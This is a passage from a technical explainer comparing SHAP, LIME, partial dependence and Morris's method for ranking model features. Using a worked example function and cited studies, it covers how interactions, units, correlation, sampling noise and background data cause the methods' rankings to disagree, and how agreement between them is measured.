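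Averaging over many rows removes this difference if the model is linear and the features have the same distribution, but not if the model is curved. In the example function, x1 has an average slope of 3 and an average contribution of 1.5, a ratio of 2. For x2 the averages are 5 and 1.28, a ratio of almost 4. The parabola is steep near both ends of the range, but it falls and then rises, so the steep parts partly cancel and the output never gets very far from its average. LIME therefore ranks x2 above x1, while SHAP ranks x1 first.

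The difference would become extreme if the function had a small, rapidly oscillating fifth term, 0.1 sin(100x5). This term never moves the output by more than 0.1, and the mean absolute SHAP value of x5 is about 0.06, by far the lowest of the five. But the term's mean absolute slope is 6.4, so LIME with a narrow enough kernel would rank x5 first. Morris's steps are much longer than the sine's period, so x5 would score at most 0.15 and come last, as it does with SHAP.

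Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) proved in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* that as two rows get closer, a feature's contribution to the move from one to the other, measured by its Shapley value, approaches the model's slope in that feature multiplied by the change in the feature. This Shapley value is the one SHAP gives with a single background row.

For example, at the row (0.5, 0, 1, 0.5), the slope for x3 is 4. If the background row is the same except that x3 and x4 are lower by 0.01, the Shapley value of x3 is 0.0396, almost exactly 4 × 0.01. If the background row is all zeros, x3 differs by 1, so the slope would predict a contribution of 4, but the Shapley value is only 2. This is because x4 also differs, by 0.5, and the Shapley values divide the joint effect between the two features.

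### Interactions

Any model can be written as a sum of parts that each depend on one feature, a pair of features, or a larger group:

f = f0 + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j) + …

The constant f0 is the average output. The main effect of feature i is the average output when x_i is known, minus f0:

f_i(x_i) = E[ f(x_i, X_rest) ] − f0

The interaction of two features is whatever remains when both are known, after subtracting f0 and their main effects:

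f_ij(x_i, x_j) = E[ f(x_i, x_j, X_rest) ] − f_i(x_i) − f_j(x_j) − f0

Larger groups follow the same pattern. When the features are independent, statisticians call this the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition. In the example function, f0 is 5/3, the main effects of x1 and x2 are 3x1 and 5x2² − 5/3, the main effects of x3 and x4 are zero, and the only interaction is 8x3x4.

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, classify explanation methods by how much of the interactions they give to each feature. One of their examples is x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, where the features are independent and average zero. At (1, 1, 1) every term equals 1, and x1 can get three different scores:

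- **1**, if the method leaves interactions out, as partial dependence does.
- **1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 1.83**, if it splits each interaction equally among the features involved, as SHAP does.
- **3**, if it counts every interaction in full.

Morris's method counts an interaction in full for each feature involved, so the elementary effects of x3 and x4 each include the whole change in 8x3x4 when that feature moves. The slopes from narrow-kernel LIME also include every part of the model that contains the feature. Fumagalli and colleagues note that their framework does not fully cover LIME, because LIME also depends on distances, and a wide kernel can average an interaction away.

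To show the effect of this choice alone, the next table uses the mean absolute size of each part of the example function and changes only how the interaction is treated.

| Treatment of the interaction | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1.5 | 1.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Split equally | 1.5 | 1.28 | 1 | 1 |
| Counted in full for each feature | 1.5 | 1.28 | 2 | 2 |

Morris's method counts the interaction in full, which is enough to move x3 and x4 from last place to first. SHAP and partial dependence agree here partly because the coefficient of x3x4 is only 8. If it were 13, x3 and x4 would each have a mean absolute SHAP value of 1.63 and rank first, but their partial dependence scores would still be zero.

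The same thing can happen in real models. Fumagalli and colleagues trained a model made of many small decision trees on California house prices. Median income had almost no main effect on the variance of the predictions, but a strong effect once they counted its interactions, particularly those with latitude and longitude. A ranking based on partial dependence would therefore miss most of income's effect in this model.

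Interactions can also cancel a main effect within a single SHAP value. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, use the function x1 + x2 + 2x1x2, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.3. When x1 = 1 and x2 = −0.7, the main effect of x1 is 0.4 and its share of the interaction is −0.4, so its SHAP value is zero.

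This cancellation can remain after averaging over rows. Suppose the model is x1 + 2x1x2, and each feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The absolute SHAP value of x1 is 2 in half of the rows and 0 in the other half, while that of x2 is always 1. Both average 1, so the features tie, although only x1 has a main effect. Hiabu and colleagues suggest taking the absolute value of each part before adding the parts, which gives x1 a score of 2 and x2 a score of 1.

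An interaction can also give a SHAP score to a feature that has no influence near the row in question. Suppose a building's energy model uses only the heating setting in winter and only the cooling setting in summer, when each degree of the cooling setting adds 4 units. On a winter day, changing the cooling setting does nothing, so its slope is zero. But if half of the background days are in summer and the cooling setting is one degree above its average, its SHAP value is 1, because in half of the orders SHAP adds the cooling setting before setting the season to winter.

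*Regional Explanations* analyses a model of this form and treats the result as a defect in SHAP. It is a defect if the user wants to know what matters on winter days, but it is reasonable for comparing this day with the whole year. Using only winter days as the background would bring the score to zero.

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) restrict the data in this way in *GRANITE*, looking for groups of rows in which different methods agree. One of their examples contains the term 3x1x2, where x2 is always −1 or 1. Over all the data, x1 has no main effect. Among the rows where x2 is 1, the term becomes 3x1, so methods that leave interactions out give the same answer as methods that count them in full.

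A single split resolves less of the disagreement for the example function. Among the rows where x4 is positive, x3 has a main effect of 4x3 and the variance of the interaction falls from 7.11 to 1.78, so the methods disagree much less about x3. But x4 still has no main effect, because x3 is negative as often as it is positive, so resolving the disagreement about x4 also requires splitting on x3.

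### Typical rows and the whole range

The mean absolute SHAP value depends on how often each input value occurs in the data, while Morris's method spreads its runs over each input's range regardless of how rare some values are. Suppose a model of a cooling system is x1 + 10x2, where x1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and x2 is 1 in the 1% of readings taken when a pump is off and 0 in the rest. The mean absolute SHAP value is 0.25 for x1 and 0.20 for x2, so x1 ranks first. With Morris's method, x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 10, so x2 ranks first.

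The model is linear and has no interactions, so the rankings differ only because of the weighting. An engineer can use SHAP's ranking to see what drives the readings on an ordinary day, and Morris's to see what could move the output most.

Partial dependence lies between the two because it averages over the other features as they occur in the data, but the user chooses the grid for the feature itself. Even when the grid follows the data, the pump (x2) ranks first, since its curve has a standard deviation of 1.0, compared with about 0.3 for x1. The pump's curve scores higher because a standard deviation gives rare large effects more weight than a mean absolute value does.

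The example function's data cover each input's range evenly, but Morris's four-level grid puts half of its points at the two ends. This explains part of the gap between the LIME and Morris scores. Borgonovo and colleagues define μ* as the average absolute slope. Morris's score becomes this average when the steps are tiny and the starting points have the same distribution as the data. For the example function, the averages are 3, 5, 4 and 4, the same as the narrow-kernel LIME scores.

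Taking the slopes only at the four grid levels raises these scores to 3, 6.67, 5.33 and 5.33, because the curve and the interaction are both steeper near the ends, but the order stays the same. Replacing the tiny steps with Morris's usual step of 4/3 then halves the score of x2 to 3.33, below x3 and x4, because the parabola reverses direction within the step. The larger step does not change the other three scores, because the output is a straight line in each of those features.

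### Units

Slopes also depend on units. A model that adds 9 points per degree Celsius adds 5 points per degree Fahrenheit. If it also adds 6 points per beat per minute of heart rate, temperature ranks above heart rate in Celsius and below it in Fahrenheit. Borgonovo and colleagues point out that slopes in different units cannot be ranked, because they are different kinds of quantity. One remedy is to multiply each slope by a chosen change in that feature, but the ranking then depends on the changes chosen.

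SHAP values and partial dependence curves are in units of the output, so converting a temperature input from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not affect them. Morris's method and LIME usually remove the input's units by rescaling, but Morris's method scales by the input's full range and LIME by its standard deviation, so the two can rank the same inputs differently.

Suppose a model adds 2 points per beat of heart rate and 1 point per unit of blood sugar. Heart rate has a standard deviation of 15 and a range of 70. Blood sugar has a standard deviation of 20 and a range of 200, because a few patients have very high values. LIME without bins multiplies each effect by the standard deviation, which gives 30 for heart rate and 20 for blood sugar. Morris's method multiplies by the range, which gives 140 and 200 and reverses the order.

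The methods also need to use the same output scale. If SHAP explains the weighted sum inside a logistic regression and Morris's method explains the probability, they are ranking the inputs of two different functions. Neither mismatch occurs in the example function, where all four features run from −1 to 1 and all four methods use the same output.

### Correlated features

When features are correlated, each method runs the model on a different set of unrealistic rows. SHAP with the marginal value function combines values from two real rows, partial dependence changes one feature in a real row, LIME samples each feature independently, and Morris's method runs the model at the corners of the input range. The training data barely constrain the model's predictions on these rows.

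An artificial model shows how much this can matter:

f = x1 + 2x3 + 10(x1 − x2)²

Suppose x1 and x2 come from two sensors that always give the same reading, x3 is independent of them, and all three are uniform between −1 and 1. In every real row the squared term is zero, so the model's output is x1 + 2x3. The scores in the table use the marginal value function for SHAP, no bins for LIME and four levels for Morris's method.

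| Score | x1 | x2 | x3 | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | x3 |
| LIME | 1 | 0 | 2 | x3 |
| Partial dependence | 3.04 | 2.98 | 1.15 | x1 |
| Morris | 13.6 | 13.3 | 2 | x1 |

Partial dependence and Morris's method put x3 last because they vary the two sensors separately, which brings in the squared term. SHAP also varies them separately, but its errors cancel: adding x1 before x2 introduces the squared term, and adding it after x2 removes the term. The errors happen to cancel because the term is symmetric in x1 and x2. If the last term were 10x1(x1 − x2), which is also zero in every real row, it would change the SHAP values. Hiabu and colleagues point out that two models with identical predictions wherever there are data can still have different SHAP values.

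The conditional value function avoids unrealistic rows, but it moves credit between correlated features. Fumagalli and colleagues tested this with four normally distributed features, one of which had no effect on the outcome. At a correlation of 0.9, all four features, including the irrelevant one, had equally high conditional scores when each was the only feature known. The scores for adding a feature to the other three were all small, because its value could almost be predicted from those three.

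Even marginal scores depend on how a model uses near-duplicate features. *FINCH* (2025), which presents a tool for visualising interactions, warns that SHAP may assign the joint influence of highly correlated features to one of them or split it between them. If x1 and x2 are copies, the models 6x1 and 3x1 + 3x2 make the same predictions. But if we add 4x3 to both models, where x3 is independent of x1 and has the same distribution, x3 ranks second in the first model and first in the second.

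All four methods would give these same rankings, so their agreement would not reveal the problem. Scoring x1 and x2 as a group would reveal it, because the group has a weight of 6 in both models. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues note in *Position Paper* (2023) that researchers in sensitivity analysis have grouped inputs for decades, while the practice is fairly new in machine learning.

Odd scores can come from the background sample rather than from correlation between inputs. De Carlo and colleagues added a feature that had a correlation of 0.99 with x1 but that their model did not use. SHAP correctly gave it a score of zero. However, x2 and x3 got different scores despite having equal weights and equal values of 0.1, and the score for x3 was negative. Marginal SHAP values in a linear model do not depend on correlations, so the background sample is a more likely reason. If x3 averaged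 slightly more than 0.1 in that sample, its score would be negative.

### When the rankings must agree

For an additive model, which has no interactions, marginal SHAP and partial dependence contain the same information. Hiabu and colleagues showed that a feature's partial dependence curve is the constant f0 plus the feature's main effect, and that its marginal SHAP value is the main effect plus an equal share of each interaction involving that feature. Without interactions, a feature's SHAP value is therefore the height of its partial dependence curve above or below the average output, even when features are correlated. In the example function, the curve for x1 is at 3.17 when x1 is 0.5, and subtracting the average of 1.67 gives the SHAP value, 1.5.

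The SHAP and partial dependence rankings are certain to match only if the user turns both sets of values into scores in the same way. The cooling-system model is additive, yet the mean absolute SHAP value ranks x1 first and the standard deviation of the partial dependence curve ranks the pump first. Using the standard deviation for both, over the same rows, would give identical scores.

Morris's method and SHAP can disagree even when a model is additive. Without its interaction, the example function would be 3x1 + 5x2², and Morris's method on a four-level grid would still rank x2 first, while SHAP would rank x1 first. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) suggests that LIME and SHAP give similar results for additive models, and that interactions may explain why they sometimes disagree even about the sign of an effect. That is a reasonable rule of thumb for smooth models, but the ripple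 in x5 is also additive, and narrow-kernel LIME would rank x5 first while SHAP would rank it last.

For a linear model, each score is the absolute value of the feature's weight multiplied by a measure of the feature's spread:

| Method | Measure of spread |
|---|---|
| SHAP | Mean absolute distance from the average |
| LIME, standardised and without bins | Standard deviation |
| Partial dependence, grid following the data | Standard deviation |
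| Morris, effects per full range | Range |

If the features are independent and have the same distribution and range, each method multiplies every weight by the same number, so all four rank the features by the size of their weights. Equal ranges alone do not guarantee this, as the pump example shows. When the model is exactly linear, independence matters only for conditional SHAP, because correlations do not affect the other scores in the table.

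For a nonlinear model, Sobol indices can indicate how much disagreement to expect from interactions. When features are independent, a feature's Shapley effect lies between the variance it explains alone and the total variance it explains, including all its interactions. For x3 in the example function, the Shapley effect is 3.56, and these bounds are 0 and 7.11. Borgonovo and colleagues proved a similar rule for Shapley values that explain the change in output between two rows, which holds if raising the features never produces a negative main effect or interaction.

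In one sense, the gap between the variance a feature explains alone and its total variance measures this disagreement exactly. Herbinger and colleagues proved that, for independent features, the sum of these gaps equals the average squared difference between local scores that leave interactions out and local scores that count them in full, also summed over the features. In the example function, this sum is 14.2, all of it from x3 and x4.

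### Interpretable machine learning as sensitivity analysis

Researchers in two fields worked out much of this mathematics separately. Scholbeck and colleagues argue that interpretable machine learning is a form of sensitivity analysis, the study of how a system's inputs affect its output. The decomposition into main effects and interactions goes back to Wassily Hoeffding in 1948, and Sobol indices are based on it. According to Scholbeck and colleagues, Friedman redeveloped the same idea in partial dependence. Art Owen applied Shapley values to the variance of simulations in 2014, three years before Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP. Borgonovo and colleagues add that neural network researchers had independently developed μ* in the form of an average absolute slope.

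The methods also follow similar procedures. Scholbeck (2024), in *Bridging Gaps in Interpretable Machine Learning*, describes model-agnostic methods in four stages: sampling, intervention, prediction and aggregation. Partial dependence and Morris's method both fit this description, although partial dependence averages the model's outputs and Morris's method averages the absolute changes in them.

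Scholbeck and colleagues want sensitivity analysis and machine learning to share methods and credit each other's work. For rankings, the most useful habit machine learning could borrow from sensitivity analysis is stating the purpose first. Sensitivity analysts distinguish between finding the most important inputs and finding inputs that can safely be fixed at a constant value. Scholbeck and colleagues observe that in machine learning, the method itself often determines what "importance" means, and scores from different methods often cannot be compared.

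Deciding which sensors to leave out means deciding which inputs can be fixed. In the example function, fixing x3 at zero would remove the whole interaction and 58% of the output's variance, so x3's partial dependence score of zero doesn't mean that its sensor is unnecessary. A total Sobol index would show the effect of x3 directly, and Morris's method would at least rank x3 near the top.

Machine-learning interpretation and sensitivity analysis of simulations share mathematics but are not interchangeable. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, also connect SHAP to functional ANOVA, but find the practical consequences less obvious. Machine-learning models are quick to run and may have thousands of features, whereas simulations are often slow and have relatively few inputs. Scholbeck and colleagues also acknowledge that an analyst can often run a physical simulation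 anywhere in its input range and trust the output, whereas a trained model may have had no training data in much of that range. They suggest computing elementary effects only where the training data are dense.

Borgonovo and colleagues show that the purpose of an analysis can change the ranking even when every score is a Shapley value. They trained a neural network to predict the medical insurance premiums of 986 people from ten features. Age ranked first when they measured importance by variance over everyone, but having had a transplant ranked first among people aged 30 to 40. They also compared the people with the lowest and highest premiums at each age. Transplants, chronic diseases and weight generally explained most of the difference, and age could not explain any of it because both people were the same age.

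They conclude that there is "no universal strategy" for analysing a model. They are also wary of turning local scores into a global ranking, since a user could just as well summarise the scores by their largest absolute value or 95th percentile as by their average. They advise comparing any such ranking with one from a measure designed for the whole data set, such as Shapley effects.

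## How far LIME and SHAP vary when nothing important has changed

The same method can produce two different rankings of the same features. With a real model, LIME and KernelSHAP usually estimate their scores from random samples, and both depend on settings that users often leave at their defaults. Before concluding that SHAP and LIME disagree about a model, a user needs to know how much each method's own rankings vary.

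An explanation can change because the method draws new random samples, the user picks different background data or settings, the input changes slightly, or someone replaces the model with another that is about as accurate. The table shows which of these changes affect each method.

| What changes | LIME | KernelSHAP | TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws only | Varies | Varies, unless it uses every coalition | Does not vary |
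| Background data or settings | Varies | Varies | Varies in the version that uses background rows |
| The input, slightly | Varies | Varies | Varies |
| The model | Varies | Varies | Varies |

TreeSHAP covers every coalition, so it has no noise from sampling them. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) used two versions of TreeSHAP. One weights branches by training rows and needs no background sample. The other uses a background, for which the study drew 1,000 training rows. Its results are exact for those rows, but another 1,000 would give slightly different scores. Both versions also depend on the trees themselves. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) warns that small changes to the training data can significantly alter the trees and therefore the attributions.

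### Repeated runs

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, trained a random forest on 30 measurements of each breast tumour and ran LIME 100 times on one case, with 1,000 artificial rows per run. Only three features consistently ranked in the top five, and their order changed between runs. The LIME package's default of 5,000 rows would roughly halve the random error.

LIME did much worse on a neural network that predicted sepsis from 25 measurements at 24 points in time, which LIME treated as 600 features. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement between runs by the Jaccard index, the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Over 20 runs, the index for the top five features averaged 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another. Two lists of five that share two features have an index of 0.25, so two runs typically had only one or two of their top five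 features in common.

KernelSHAP varies because it samples coalitions. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, ran it 250 times on one prediction from a model of census data. Almost all of the error was variance, meaning the estimates scattered around the correct values instead of being consistently too high or too low. The variance was inversely proportional to the number of coalitions, so four times as many coalitions would halve the typical error.

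Patel measured the noise of both methods on the 12-feature random forest that predicts incomes. Patel froze the model after training and explained its predictions for the same 120 people, three times each with KernelSHAP and five times each with LIME. Patel repeated this for several versions of the age column, producing 3,240 KernelSHAP and 5,400 LIME explanations in total.

When only the random seed changed, the median Spearman correlation between two rankings of a person's features was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. With 12 features, swapping two neighbours in a ranking gives a correlation of 0.993. A correlation of 0.944 requires larger changes, such as two separate swaps between features that are two ranks apart. The top three features usually stayed the same with both methods, so most of the changes were lower in the rankings.

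LIME's score for age varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as KernelSHAP's, after Patel divided each score by the total size of the scores in its explanation. Patel cautions that the methods used unequal numbers of model inputs. Each KernelSHAP explanation used 60,000 (1,500 coalitions, each combined with 40 background rows), while each LIME explanation used 5,000. Giving LIME twelve times as many inputs would reduce its variation by a factor of about 3.5, enough to remove most of the difference. The 40 background rows also appear to have stayed the same between runs, so KernelSHAP's measured variation probably leaves out what new background rows would add.

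Patel also rounded each age to the midpoint of one of three, five or ten bands, either of equal width or with equal numbers of people. This typically changed KernelSHAP's score for age by 2.4 to 59 times as much as the score varied between runs. These ratios are large mainly because KernelSHAP varied so little between runs. The largest median change from rounding was about two percentage points of predicted probability. The rankings hardly changed, with a median correlation of at least 0.979 and usually the same top three, though someone comparing the size of age's effect with that of occupation might have noticed a difference.

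The change in SHAP's scores is not necessarily a fault, because banding ages changed the model's inputs. Patel proved that, for KernelSHAP, banding ages before they reach the model is equivalent to explaining the original model after rounding the ages of both the person being explained and the background people. Even so, the model's predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people.

LIME's rankings before and after banding had a median correlation of at least 0.986, higher than the 0.944 between two ordinary runs. Patel used the same random seed before and after banding, so both explanations used the same artificial rows, whereas the ordinary runs used different ones. The higher correlation therefore doesn't mean that banding made LIME steadier. The experiment also covered only one data set, one altered feature and one model.

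### Different background data

SHAP's ranking can change with the random choice of background rows, even when the method uses every coalition. In the example function at (0.5, 0, 1, 0.5), the exact attributions are 1.5 for x1 and −1.67 for x2, so x2 ranks higher by magnitude. Because a random sample's averages differ slightly from the true ones, x1 ranks above x2 in about 23% of samples of 100 background rows and about 1% of samples of 1,000.

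The global ranking is steadier. The mean absolute SHAP values are 1.5 for x1 and 1.28 for x2, and using a background of 100 rows typically changes them by only about 0.02, so x1 still ranks above x2. Explaining more rows does not remove this error, because every explanation uses the same background.

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, used a version of SHAP designed for neural networks to rank the inputs of a network that predicted deaths in intensive care. They repeated the ranking with 100 random backgrounds at each of several sizes. Increasing the background from 100 rows, the number suggested in SHAP's documentation, to 1,000 cut the variance of the SHAP values by a factor of 5 to 23. The exact order of the inputs still varied, even though each ranking averaged over 13,476 patients.

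The top and bottom quarters of the ranking were more stable than the middle. This is partly because Yuan and colleagues measured stability by comparing which features fell in each quarter. A feature in the top quarter can only leave it by moving down, while one in the second quarter can leave in either direction.

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found larger changes in explanations of single predictions. They used five random backgrounds of 100 rows on each of four data sets. In one example, a model rejected a loan application with high confidence, and the top three features from two SHAP runs on that applicant did not overlap at all. The loan data had 16 features, too many for KernelSHAP to use every coalition within its budget, so coalition sampling may have contributed. The other three data sets had at most ten features, few enough to cover every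 coalition, so any differences there between KernelSHAP runs on the same model must have come from the background. Patel's correlation of 0.997 is therefore not a good guide to how much a SHAP ranking can vary in total.

Using cluster centres instead of random rows as background data makes SHAP more repeatable, but Hwang and colleagues found that the scores could differ sharply from those computed with the full training set. InterpretML uses a single median row as the background, which never varies but can also change the ranking. LIME has no background data in this sense, but changing its kernel width can also reorder features.

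### Nearly identical inputs

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that similar inputs should have similar explanations. They measured the worst violation near an input x as

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where e(x) is the list of scores for x, the bars measure distance, and the maximum is over inputs x′ close to x. A large L means that a small change in the input can change the explanation a great deal.

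LIME and SHAP both gave stable explanations for a linear classifier, but their explanations for a small neural network varied considerably between some neighbouring inputs. In another test, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added faint noise to an image of a handwritten digit. The classifier's confidence barely changed, but the explanations, including LIME's, did change, some dramatically.

Some of these jumps come from the explanation method. In the example function, moving x1 from 0.5 to 0.51 crosses the edge of a default LIME bin and adds 2 to x1's coefficient, so L is at least 200. The same move raises the exact SHAP value of x1 by 0.03, which is a ratio of only 3.

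Other jumps come from the model. The decision tree that predicts 10 for heart rates above 100 and 2 otherwise has an average prediction of 4.4, so the SHAP value of heart rate is −2.4 at 100 beats per minute and +5.6 at 101. TreeSHAP reproduces this jump exactly, and a smoother explanation would hide the jump in the model's predictions. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that an explanation used for debugging should include such quirks. They think an explanation used to understand the phenomenon behind the data should be at least as stable as the model, and perhaps more stable.

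The measure L also reflects sampling noise. Two LIME runs differ somewhat even on the same input, and dividing that difference by a very small distance makes it large. A high L for a randomised method is therefore hard to interpret without repeated runs on one input.

### Equally accurate models

Many models can fit the same data about equally well while relying on different features. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

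Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six kinds of model to predict whether medical supplies would travel by air or by surface. They retrained each model 20 times on different random splits of the data and compared the SHAP rankings for all 190 pairs of runs. The Jaccard index for the top five features averaged 0.80 and 0.76 for the two tree-based models, but only 0.38 for a small neural network, where two runs typically shared two or three of their top five features.

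Rankings from different kinds of model had an average top-five index of 0.44, or about three shared features, although the models' accuracies were within four percentage points of one another. The Spearman correlations between these rankings over all 47 features were still 0.83 to 0.98, because most features barely mattered in any of the models. A high correlation over a long list can therefore hide disagreement about the top features.

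Hwang and colleagues found that retraining the model generally changed SHAP explanations more than new background data did on small data sets, and less on large ones. The training objective can matter too. In *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit found that SHAP and LIME rankings were less stable for models trained to minimise the cost of mistakes on each loan than for ordinary credit models, especially when one class was much rarer than the other.

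Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, compared how LIME and SHAP explain models of nearly equal accuracy. They trained 85 models to predict the quality of red wines from 11 chemical measurements and kept the 27 whose mean squared error was within 15% of the best. These were random forests, similar tree ensembles and boosted trees. Spieker and colleagues then used both methods to explain each model's predictions for 50 wines.

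LIME ranked the same feature first for essentially every model and every wine. SHAP's top feature differed in 12% of the comparisons between two models. On California house prices, where 16 models qualified, the top feature differed in 3% of comparisons for LIME and 10% for SHAP.

LIME's consistency is desirable only if the models really do rely on the same feature. Spieker and colleagues leave open the possibility that LIME misses differences between them. LIME's default neighbourhood covers much of the data, so its coefficients may capture a broad trend that all accurate models share and average away their local differences.

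The differences SHAP finds between models may not be real either. When SHAP ranked different features first for two models, Spieker and colleagues checked whether each model was more sensitive than the other to its own top feature. In 66% of cases for wine and 76% for housing, at least one model was not. They suggest that many of the differences come from the explanation method and not from the models.

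That conclusion is uncertain because the test measures how much the prediction changes when one feature moves by a fixed amount, which is closer to what LIME measures than to what SHAP does. In the example function, when x2 is zero, its SHAP value is −1.67, although changing x2 slightly has almost no effect. Two models can therefore have different top SHAP features for good reasons and still fail the test.

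### Reducing sampling noise

The simplest remedy is to use more samples, but the number needed can be hard to predict. *GLIME* (2023) gives a number of artificial rows that guarantees accurate LIME coefficients when every feature is either on or off. It grows in proportion to

d⁵ × 2^(4d) × e^(4/σ²)

where d is the number of features and σ is the kernel width, leaving out factors for the accuracy and confidence required. Adding one feature multiplies the number by more than 16, and narrowing the kernel from 1 to 0.5 multiplies it by about 160,000. This is a worst-case guarantee, and LIME often needs far fewer rows in practice.

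KernelSHAP can use its samples more efficiently through paired sampling, which matches each coalition it draws with the complement, the set of features that the coalition leaves out. For example, it pairs {x1, x3} with {x2, x4}. An unpaired sample might include x3 without x4 more often than x4 without x3, which would distort how KernelSHAP splits their interaction. Pairing makes the two cases equally frequent. In the example function, the only interaction involves two features, so pairing removes the coalition-sampling error completely once there are enough pairs to fit the regression.

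On four data sets, Covert and Lee found that ordinary KernelSHAP needed 2.5 to 14 times as many samples as the paired version to reach the same accuracy, about 9 times on average. *Shapley Values* (2025) later proved that pairing helps and obtained very accurate estimates from 256 samples in one example. Pairing does not reduce the variation caused by the choice of background data.

Covert and Lee also proposed a stopping rule, under which KernelSHAP keeps sampling until the largest standard deviation of any score is less than, for example, 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. This controls the error in the scores but does not fix every feature's rank. If the scores run from 0 to 10, two features that differ by 0.05 may still swap places. The estimate of the standard deviation can also be inaccurate. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) reports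 that a method based on Covert and Lee's approach occasionally gave highly inaccurate results.

S-LIME, the method that Zhou and colleagues developed, applies a stopping test to the order in which LIME selects features. At each step, LIME's lasso adds the feature most correlated with the part of the output that it has not yet explained. S-LIME compares the two leading candidates and tests whether the same one would probably win with a fresh set of artificial rows. If the result is too uncertain, it increases the number of rows from n to

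n′ = n × (Z_required / Z_observed)²

and starts again. Z is the gap between the two candidates divided by its random error. If the observed Z is half the required value, S-LIME uses four times as many rows.

On the breast tumour data, S-LIME raised the average Jaccard index for the top five features from 0.59 to 0.85. For the two sepsis patients, it raised the index from 0.26 to 1.0 and from 0.18 to 0.78, with a limit of 100,000 rows. S-LIME needs a limit because no number of rows can separate two equally important features, such as x3 and x4 in the example function when they have the same value. The test controls only sampling noise. It does not show whether the kernel width is suitable or whether another model would give the same ranking.

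Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, developed BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which give each score a range of plausible values called a credible interval. They tested the method by computing 95% intervals from 100 samples and checking how often these contained the score from 10,000 samples. Depending on the data, the intervals contained that score 91% to 97% of the time for BayesLIME and 88% to 98% of the time for BayesSHAP.

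Both methods can also use a small initial sample to estimate how many more samples they need to reach an interval of a chosen width. For images of the digit 4, the estimates ranged from 200 to 20,000, so using the same number for every image would waste computing time on some and leave the explanations of others too noisy.

A narrow interval means only that more samples would give a similar score. If a straight line fits the model poorly, the intervals around its coefficients still shrink towards zero width as the sample grows. Slack and colleagues therefore report the error of the linear fit separately.

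### Reporting ranks with their uncertainty

Ranks matter more than exact scores when the goal is to choose a few important features. *SHAP@k* (2023) therefore aims to identify the top k features with a stated probability, using confidence intervals to decide how much to sample. This can save time when a clear gap separates the top k from the rest, because the order within each group does not matter.

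A simpler approach that works with any method is to run it several times and report the range of ranks for each feature. The runs should vary whatever the user is unsure about. Changing the random seed shows the sampling noise, changing the background rows shows how much SHAP depends on them, and retraining shows whether the ranking holds across models. Patel recommends reporting the variation between ordinary reruns alongside any claim that a change in the data or settings has altered an explanation.

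Another source of uncertainty is the choice of rows to explain. Kim and colleagues resample these rows in φ-Table, but they measure how stable a linear summary fitted to SHAP's highest-ranked features is, not how stable the SHAP ranking itself is. They note that their confidence intervals do not account for using SHAP to choose those features.

Features whose order keeps changing between runs should share a rank. If the global SHAP ranking for the example function were repeated, each time with a new random background of 100 rows, x1 would come first and x2 second, but x3 and x4 would keep swapping places, so a report should list them as tied for third.

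## How often the rankings agree on benchmark data

If two LIME runs rank one person's features differently, no other method's ranking can match both, so run-to-run noise limits how closely two methods can agree. Researchers comparing methods on benchmark data often find much more disagreement than this noise can explain, but the amount varies widely with the data, the model and how they measure agreement.

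### Measures of agreement

Suppose SHAP and LIME explain one patient's risk score as follows. Ranks depend on the size of a score, not its sign.

| Feature | SHAP score | SHAP rank | LIME score | LIME rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | +10 | 1 | +6 | 3 |
| Heart rate | +7 | 2 | +20 | 1 |
| Blood pressure | −5 | 3 | +12 | 2 |
| Temperature | +2 | 4 | +3 | 4 |
| Oxygen level | −1 | 5 | −2 | 5 |

The two methods have the same top three features, but none of the three is in the same position in both lists. Whether this counts as agreement depends on the measure. The next table gives the results for six measures from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues. The first four use the top three features, and the last two use all five.

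| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k overlap | Share of the top k features that appear in both lists | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that match in both position and sign | 0 |
| Pairwise order | Share of all pairs of features that both lists put in the same order | 0.8 |
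| Spearman correlation | Similarity of the two full orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.7 |

There are ten pairs of features, and the lists disagree about two of them: age and heart rate, and age and blood pressure. The formula for the Spearman correlation, when there are no ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [ n(n² − 1) ]

where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. In the example, the squared differences are 4, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

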